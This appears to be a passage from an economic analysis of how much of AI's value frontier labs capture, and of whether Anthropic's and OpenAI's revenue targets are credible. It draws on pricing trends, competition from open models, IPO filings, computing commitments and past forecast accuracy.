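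Luna already costs less than $1,000 a year, but it can't do most people's jobs. The more capable models cost 13 to 48 times as much, and none can yet do a whole job unsupervised.

### What competition does to the price

If two labs sell equally good models that cost $600 a year to run, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less. They can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $600, however much a person would charge for the same work.

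A lab with a better model can charge more and earn a high gross margin, yet still capture little of the value of the work. Suppose a rival's model costs customers $1,000 a year and fails on 10% of tasks, while the better model fails on 5%. In a $60,000-a-year job, avoiding the extra failures is worth $3,000, so customers would pay up to $4,000 for the better model. If the lab charges that much and spends $600 running the model, its gross margin is 85%, but its capture rate is only about 7% ($4,000 of $60,000).

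A shortage of computing power also keeps prices up. If there were only enough computers for 50 million of the 100 million jobs, sellers could raise prices until half the demand disappeared. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The difficulty of switching models protects labs much less. Woolf points out that programmers can often switch by changing a single setting. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Switching is harder for a bank or hospital that has to test and approve each new model.

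### How soon cheaper models catch up

A quality lead is worth less if it doesn't last. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

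Open models have also become good enough for much of the work that made Anthropic successful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks. On Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, according to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News).

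Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money developers spent on models through Vercel. Switching models is especially easy there, so developers were probably paying for quality. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that some customers save the expensive models for difficult tasks and use open ones for the rest, which can cut their bills by up to 95%.

Prices per token exaggerate the difference in cost, because a better model may need fewer attempts. Semafor puts Anthropic's Fable at roughly 50 times the price per token of DeepSeek's V4. But the Swedish report *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* cites tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Opus 5, set to think for a moderate time, matched Kimi K3 at its highest setting on both results and cost per task.

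Slow adoption makes a short lead even less valuable. If a large company takes a year to adopt a new capability and open models catch up in four months, a cheap alternative will have been available for eight months by the time the company starts paying. The economy would still benefit, but the lab that developed the capability first would earn little from that customer.

### Falling prices and rising revenue

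The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Epoch AI found that the price of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a test of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent at the time of the estimate, and Epoch warned that they might not continue.

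Other measures show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Hürriyet Daily News reports an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research firm, that the price of processing the same text at the same level of performance fell 97% between the end of 2024 and November 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, or roughly sixfold a year.

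Customers' average bills fall much more slowly because they keep moving to better models. A job can bring AI sellers a lot of money when AI first becomes able to do it and very little a few years later. Suppose AI learns to do another $1 trillion worth of human work each year, sellers charge half of human pay for new work, and competition then divides the price by six each year. Sellers would earn $500 billion from the newest work, $83 billion from the previous year's and $14 billion from the work added the year before that.

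In this simplified example, revenue levels off at about $600 billion even though AI takes over another $1 trillion of work each year. After ten years, the overall capture rate is 6%. If AI stopped improving, revenue would fall to $100 billion within a year, unless lower prices attracted much new demand.

Anthropic's sales already depend heavily on new models. Models released in the six months to 30 September 2026 supplied over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. This figure overstates the dependence, since many customers routinely move to the latest version, but it suggests that Anthropic would struggle to sustain its revenue with older models alone.

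### Why Anthropic's margins are still high

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, a gross margin of about 85%. In 2024 the margin was minus 94%, and in late 2025 the company expected it to reach only 77% by 2028, according to The Decoder. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) also underestimated the margin, putting it at about 44% for the second quarter.

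The 85% margin leaves out large costs. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue after paying for marketing and sales partners' fees. Models also go out of date quickly, so part of the research budget is a cost of staying in business. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development spending, an arbitrary share, as a cost of revenue would give a margin of about 55.5%. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* reports an operating loss of $693 million, which includes all of Anthropic's operating costs.

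These figures also come from before most of the price cuts. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on 30 July, and that both labs released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September. Anthropic told investors that it had made its September cuts "while preserving our margins", and said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than the model it replaced. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, which suggests that the price war hadn't yet done much damage.

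This evidence suggests that capture rates are very low for work that AI has been able to do for a few years, and much higher for work that only the newest models can do. Competition has forced labs to pass many of their cost savings on to customers, but it hasn't pushed the price of the best models down to what they cost to run. An overall capture rate of 1.7% by 2030 looks unlikely unless the leading labs lose their quality advantage.

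Prices also can't stay near running costs unless someone else pays for training. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, more than twice what it spent serving customers. Meta could pay for such research from advertising, or a government could from taxes. If nobody did, existing AI would stay cheap and keep spreading, but progress would slow.

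### Where the value would go

Suppose employers in the opening example buy from application firms, which build products such as legal research tools on top of a lab's model, instead of buying from the lab directly. The application firm charges $10,000 a year and pays the lab $1,000, and the lab spends $600 on computing. The table shows how these invented prices would divide the $6 trillion.

| Who receives it | Per year of one person's work | Total |
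|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and cloud companies | $600 | $60 billion |
| Labs, after paying for computing | $400 | $40 billion |
| Application firms, after paying the lab | $9,000 | $900 billion |
| Employers and their customers | $50,000 | $5 trillion |

Chipmakers and cloud companies currently get much more of the labs' revenue than the labs keep. For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded about $55 of spending on computing and infrastructure. If models became interchangeable while chips stayed scarce, suppliers could raise their prices and take most of what remained.

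But suppliers can't take more from the labs than the labs' customers and investors provide. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, slightly more than the revenue of all sellers in the opening example. Anthropic could cancel some of that spending, but it probably couldn't pay for the rest for long. Suppliers would do much better if customers bypassed the labs and ran open models on rented computers. The customers' money would then go to cloud companies and chipmakers without appearing in any lab's revenue.

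An application firm can profit from competition between labs because it can switch to a cheaper model without its customers noticing. A law firm that stores its documents and procedures in a research tool can't switch tools as easily, so the tool's owner can keep prices high. The owner's position is weaker if a lab starts selling a similar tool.

Employers would keep their savings as profit only until competitors using the same AI forced them to cut prices. Consumers would then get much of the $5 trillion.

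People also benefit from AI that they use for free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave US consumers a surplus, or value beyond what they paid, of $97 billion in 2024. In online experiments, they offered people various sums of money to give up their AI tools for a month. Users required about $98 on average, and roughly 82 million Americans used the tools. Collis and Brynjolfsson put four leading sellers' US revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion that year, or 7% of the revenue and surplus combined.

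This is evidence that users can gain far more than developers earn, but it doesn't measure the share of value developers capture when AI is used for work. It covers personal value, and people often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The sellers were also attracting users with free products, which they may offer less generously once they need to make a profit.

### When the best models aren't for sale

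Some of the strongest models may bring in little revenue because customers can't use them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, for example. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would give the model's full cyber abilities to only a small group of testers.

Restrictions like these can explain a missed revenue target, but they usually can't explain how AI could transform the economy while its developers earn little, because a model that few people use won't change most businesses. A government could be an exception if it used a restricted model in its own laboratories, armed forces or public services. Restrictions may reduce a lab's sales only temporarily. If open models continue to trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, customers will soon get similar abilities elsewhere.

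Labs can also keep their best models for themselves. At most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 was for serving customers. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them, and says it had more demand than it could meet. Each dollar of computing it kept for research may therefore have cost it several dollars in sales. The company seems to expect better models to be worth more than those lost sales.

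If labs mainly use AI to build better AI, revenue comes later, and so do changes to most of the economy. A lab might instead use its models to run other businesses. If it designed its own drugs, for example, it might earn very little from selling AI and a great deal from selling medicine. Its total revenue could still meet the target, so a forecast that counted only model sales would underestimate what its AI could do.

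### Taxes and state control

A tax on profits would reduce what shareholders receive without directly changing revenue. If a lab had $500 billion in revenue and $100 billion in profit, a 50% tax would take $50 billion, but the lab would still meet a $500 billion revenue target. A tax on each use of AI would raise the price to customers and probably reduce sales.

Price controls could have a much larger effect. Many governments cap electricity companies' prices at their costs plus a modest return. If a regulator allowed a 10% return on the $600 running cost in the earlier example, the price would be $660 instead of $4,000. Unless customers bought much more, the lab's revenue would fall by more than 80% even though its AI was just as capable. The regulated price would also have to cover training costs, or the lab would have no reason to develop another model.

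A state that took over a lab could supply the lab's AI to schools and hospitals for free. The lab might then report almost no revenue, even as its AI shortened waiting lists or lowered public spending.

### Cheap, or not capable enough?

If the labs miss their targets, other evidence could help explain why. The table compares what we would expect to see in each case.

| Evidence | AI is capable but cheap | AI is not capable enough |
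|---|---|---|
| Price of completing a given task | Falls quickly | May also fall, but lower prices bring in few new tasks |
| Completed work handed to AI | Grows much faster than revenue | Stalls along with revenue |
| Hiring at firms that use AI most | Firms need fewer people for the same output | Firms keep hiring for the same jobs |
| Checking and correcting AI's work | Takes less and less time | Still takes up most of the time saved |
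| Prices of services such as translation | Fall as competitors adopt AI | Change little |

Falling prices alone don't distinguish the two, because labs might also cut the price of a product that disappoints customers. Customers' response to a price cut is more informative. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors that cheaper models had increased usage and that it might cut prices further. In Vercel's data, which Woolf cites, the average cost of a token fell to 43% of its April 2026 level by October while total spending rose. Developers on the platform must therefore have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens.

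So far this looks more like capable AI getting cheaper, at least for programming. But tokens measure how much text a model processes, not how much useful work it does. An agent that fails three times before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. Heavy users of coding agents have also released only modestly more software. The number of completed tasks that customers accept without major changes would be much better evidence, but labs rarely publish it.

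Hiring and service prices also reflect AI that no frontier lab sells. If a translation agency ran an open model on its own computers, halved its prices and did the same work with a quarter of its staff, that would be good evidence of capable AI, even though OpenAI and Anthropic earned nothing from it.

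## Do the labs believe their own targets?

Anthropic's leaders probably believe their revenue target for 2028, in the sense that they think the company is more likely than not to reach it. There is weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders believe their target for 2030. If a lab chose its target mainly to raise money, the target is poor evidence of what its leaders expect AI to do.

### What a target can mean

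A company can honestly produce several forecasts for the same year. Suppose its managers see a 25% chance of $50 billion in revenue, a 50% chance of $100 billion and a 25% chance of $300 billion. Their median forecast is $100 billion, their average is about $138 billion and their best case is $300 billion. If only the best case leaks, investors will overestimate how much revenue the managers expect, even though nobody has lied.

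In mid-2025, The Information's *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* reported that Anthropic's "base case" for 2025 revenue was $2 billion and its "optimistic case" was $4 billion. Reuters reported a figure of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 without labeling it, so it could be either a base case or an optimistic one.

Managers also set goals for their staff, often higher than they expect the staff to reach, because a sales team that meets every goal probably had easy ones. A company that wants a high valuation, a loan or a supplier's trust also has a reason to set a high target, and OpenAI's $350 billion target appeared in a presentation related to a computing deal. A company about to list its shares may prefer a low target, since missing an early forecast could hurt the share price.

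### What the law allows

US law discourages companies from publishing forecasts before an IPO. Since 1995, a "safe harbour" has protected companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections, that turn out to be wrong. But the statute (*Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, U.S. Code) excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering". It also applies only to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so it doesn't cover what OpenAI tells private investors.

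A company may still publish a forecast before its IPO, and it would have other defences if someone sued. One is the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, described in Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), which lets a company point to the warnings that accompanied its forecast. In practice, companies don't take the risk, according to Rose's *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* (2022). The usual argument for the IPO exclusion is that investors know little about a company that is new to the market, so its managers could easily mislead them. Rose, a law professor, finds this too simple and argues that hiding managers' projections harms reasonable investors.

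Separate "gun-jumping" rules restrict what a company can say while it is going public. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to them, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic would therefore have had good reason not to publish a 2028 target whether or not its leaders believed in one. It can speak more freely now that it is listed. The safe harbour protects a forecast if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that managers knew it was false. Either condition is enough, so the statute's wording could protect even a forecast that managers privately doubted, if it carried those warnings.

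### Forecasts from the underwriters

Investors still want forecasts before an IPO, so they get them from the banks selling the shares. The company usually explains its plans to the banks' analysts, who build their own models and discuss them with large investors. For example, Goldman's representatives gave their Anthropic figures to a potential investor orally. Small investors hear such numbers only if someone leaks them.

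Research suggests treating these forecasts with caution. *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that analysts at underwriting banks gave more favourable growth forecasts and recommendations than other analysts did. The underwriters' analysts did not generally forecast higher earnings, so their optimism was mainly about the longer term. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than shares recommended by other analysts.

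Both studies are old. In 2003, a settlement with regulators forced ten large firms, including Goldman, to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Companies may also choose banks whose analysts already like them, in which case the optimism is sincere.

Goldman's forecast of $685 billion for Anthropic in 2030 is 36% higher than New Street's. But a single comparison can't show bias, and Goldman is more cautious about cash flow. Stanciuc reports that its analysts don't expect Anthropic to have positive free cash flow until 2030, whereas Anthropic had earlier projected positive cash flow in 2028. An analyst who only wanted to sell shares would be unlikely to choose the later date.

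### How Anthropic's forecasts turned out

Anthropic's revenue has far exceeded its forecasts two years in a row. Its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion was more than twice its base case and 15% above its optimistic case. In January 2026, it projected up to $18 billion for that year and $55 billion for 2027, according to The Information's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*. By the end of September, it had booked $33.24 billion, Israel National News reports. Full-year revenue of about $53 billion would be almost three times the top of its January forecast.

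The January forecast was also much lower than past growth suggested. Anthropic's run rate had been growing about tenfold a year, and tenfold growth in booked revenue would have meant $46 billion in 2026. Anthropic told investors to expect fourfold growth at most. Its leaders were either being deliberately cautious or doubted that such fast growth could continue, and in both cases they weren't inflating the forecast.

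These two years are weaker evidence about 2028 than they seem, because the same surge in demand for coding agents affected both. Anthropic has also nearly tripled its 2028 target in less than a year, and the new target could easily be too high even though the company was too cautious before the surge.

### How OpenAI's forecasts turned out

OpenAI has roughly met its annual revenue forecasts but missed many of its internal goals. It aimed for $13 billion in 2025 and earned $13.1 billion. In April, its target for 2026 was $30 billion, and it now expects about $35 billion. Yet it missed its internal revenue target for the first quarter of 2026 and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*.

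City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* reports that OpenAI also missed its annual revenue target and several monthly ones. The annual miss is hard to reconcile with the $13.1 billion, unless OpenAI set a higher target internally than the one it gave investors. That would be normal for a company that uses ambitious targets to motivate staff.

The slow sales of October and November can't be explained this way, because they also left OpenAI well behind the year-end run rate it had forecast to investors.

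The table compares forecasts with results. Results for the whole of 2026 are estimates.

| Company | Date of forecast | What it covered | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2025 | Revenue in 2025 | $2 billion (base), $4 billion (optimistic) | $4.59 billion |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | Up to $18 billion | About $53 billion |
| OpenAI | First half of 2025 | Revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | $13.1 billion |
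| OpenAI | Early 2025 | Revenue from agents in 2025 | $3 billion | OpenAI cut the forecast to $1.4 billion |
| OpenAI | By April 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | About $35 billion |
| OpenAI | By December 2025 | Cash burn in 2026 | $17 billion | About $45 billion |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Run rate at the end of 2026 | At least $70 billion | $50 billion at the end of November |

OpenAI has predicted its revenue much better than its costs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* cited leaked figures that put the company's expected cash burn for 2026 at $17 billion. The estimate rose to $25 billion by April and $45 billion by December.

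OpenAI has also kept raising its long-range targets. In September 2025 they were still $100 billion for 2028 and $200 billion for 2030, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI projects sales of $100 billion by 2028*. Nobody can check the current 2030 target against results yet.

### Has any company grown this fast?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* tested OpenAI's 2025 plan against history. The plan was to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade:

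| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did it in five years. Epoch also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Besides Nvidia, which did so twice, it found only the drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere, whose sales levelled off and then fell over the next two years. The search relied heavily on chatbots, with some manual checks, so it could have missed a case. Because companies rarely grow that fast, Epoch concluded that OpenAI would probably fall short.

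Anthropic now looks likely to break the record for the fastest growth from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Epoch counts from the year when revenue is closest to $10 billion as a company crosses that level, which for Anthropic would be 2025. Anthropic would book $100 billion in 2027 if its run rate that year averaged only 23% above its October 2026 level. It would then have reached $100 billion in two years, starting from less than $5 billion instead of the usual $10 billion.

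OpenAI now expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, a year earlier than in the plan that Epoch called unprecedented. But its leaders have watched a direct competitor grow more than elevenfold in a year, so a lack of precedent is no longer a good reason to think that they must be insincere.

Growth may be slower from a much larger base. The companies in Epoch's comparison typically grew about 30% a year as their revenue rose from $10 billion to $100 billion. If Anthropic grew at that rate from $53 billion in 2026, its revenue would be about $90 billion in 2028 and $151 billion in 2030, less than half of its own target and less than a quarter of Goldman's forecast.

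### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

A contract is better evidence of belief than a forecast, because a lab that signs one may have to pay even if the revenue never arrives. Anthropic's computing commitments grew quickly as it prepared to go public. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA) reported that a draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that the October prospectus listed $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable.

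By the final prospectus, Anthropic's contractual obligations had reached $900.9 billion, most of them for computing, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The table lists the largest obligations. Its cancellation terms come from the September draft, in which some of the amounts were smaller.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | No, except after a default |
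| Google | At least $121.3 billion | No, and it must pay for any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | $47.2–49.2 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Some deals have exit terms, but no details for this one |
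| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Some deals have exit terms, but no details for this one |

The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $440 billion, so roughly half of the total is firm, and more may be.

Even this sum doesn't prove that Anthropic expects to meet its revenue target. About $452 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion over that period. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and its share sales were to add about $118 billion. That totals $594 billion, enough to cover the contracts and leave $142 billion for everything else. Anthropic would have to cut other spending sharply, but it could plausibly pay without any revenue growth.

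The contracts are consistent with the $190 billion to $200 billion target for 2028, but they fall far short of what Goldman's forecast would require. Goldman expects Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion on computing in 2030 alone. Anthropic's leaders could still believe the forecast, since they have time to buy more capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

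### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. If its revenue were $50 billion a year until the end of 2030, that revenue and its existing cash would total about $340 billion, less than half of the commitments. OpenAI must therefore grow very quickly, keep raising money or renegotiate the commitments.

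OpenAI's executives may disagree about whether it will grow fast enough. In April 2026, Friar, the finance chief, reportedly warned colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing if revenue didn't grow faster. Directors also questioned Altman's approach, according to The Decoder. Altman and Friar denied any rift and said they were "aligned on buying as much compute as we can", City AM reports. If the report of Friar's warning is accurate, Altman may believe the revenue target while Friar seriously doubts it.

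### Why borrowed money is weaker evidence

A company that spends its investors' or lenders' money can rationally take a bet it expects to fail. Suppose a project costs $100 and has a 30% chance of bringing in $300, and otherwise brings in nothing. It returns $90 on average, so an owner who funds it with their own money loses $10 on average. If the owner instead borrows the $100 at 10% interest and can walk away from the debt if the project fails, they gain $190 if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, for an average gain of $57. A lab's founders do lose something if the company fails, because their shares become worthless, but they lose far less than its lenders and suppliers do.

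Lenders who understand the bet should refuse it unless someone else covers their losses, as Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, sometimes does. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between the equipment's resale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, a liability that could reach about $43 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a separate company that bought chips to lease to Anthropic.

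Broadcom's willingness to take this risk suggests that it thinks Anthropic will probably pay. But Broadcom also sells the equipment, so it can accept more risk than an ordinary lender would. Amazon is in a similar position. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to lend up to $15 billion more as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Some of that money will come back to Amazon as payments for computing. A supplier that guarantees its customer's debts has accepted much of the risk, even though an investor quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) calls infrastructure suppliers "the biggest guaranteed winners".

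One financing term is better evidence of Anthropic's own confidence. Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. Anthropic would be foolish to accept this if it expected to miss the conditions, but the conditions may be well below its 2028 target.

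### The founders' share sales

Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO at $83, for about $280 million each before underwriting costs. Dario Amodei still held 202.8 million shares and restricted stock units directly and 35.9 million shares in trusts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. He sold about 1.4% of his holding and kept a stake worth almost $20 billion at the offer price.

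A sale this small reveals little about his beliefs. Someone with nearly all of his wealth in one company has good reason to sell a little even if he expects the price to rise tenfold. All seven founders sold exactly the same number of shares, which suggests they agreed on it in advance instead of each deciding how much risk to keep.

The shares they kept are only slightly better evidence. Insiders usually agree not to sell more for several months after an IPO, and a founder who sold a large part of his holding during the offering would alarm buyers. The founders' decisions once they can sell freely will be more informative.

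### The sceptics and the defenders

In April 2025, Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the technology industry, complained that The Information had accepted OpenAI's forecasts without testing them. Battelle (2025) relays the complaint in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*. OpenAI was then forecasting revenue of $129 billion for 2029, up from less than $4 billion in 2024, which would mean doubling every year for five years. Battelle called the forecast "fantasy", pointing out that Google had grown by just over 70% a year between 2003 and 2008, and Facebook by nearly 50% a year around the time it went public.

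So far, OpenAI is ahead of that forecast. Doubling each year from $4 billion would give $16 billion in 2026, and OpenAI expects more than twice as much. Battelle was right, though, that OpenAI would need to sell advertising to reach such figures. It had seemed reluctant to do so, but it now plans to earn $100 billion from ads in 2030.

Zitron's complaint about the press is still valid. Most of the labs' targets reach the public through investors or people close to the companies, who gain if others believe the targets. Reporters corrected OpenAI's inflated September run rate within two weeks, but a forecast for 2030 can stay uncorrected for years.

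New Constructs called Anthropic's listing the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026", Stanciuc writes. New Constructs' lowest valuation of the company, $144 billion, is only 2.7 times Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026, which makes sense only if very little of that revenue ever becomes profit. The best support for this view is that Anthropic has fixed costs but uncertain future sales, a risk that Tully also stresses. Anthropic itself warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. But this argument is about profit, so someone could agree with New Constructs about what the shares are worth and still think that Anthropic's leaders sincerely expect nearly $200 billion of revenue in 2028.

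The defenders' best argument is that the labs are reaching their most ambitious forecasts early. In mid-2025, The Information argued that recent growth meant the labs' projections had to be taken seriously, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's optimistic revenue forecasts for 2027 totaled $85 billion. The two companies should exceed that total a year early, with almost $90 billion in combined revenue in 2026.

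Anthropic's leaders also have a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on faith in future AI. According to Tully, the company made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026 and took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, even though it turned away demand because it lacked computing power. OpenAI's leaders don't have similar results to rely on, because their company loses far more money on less revenue. They have to believe that sales will grow about tenfold by 2030 and that investors will keep funding it until then.
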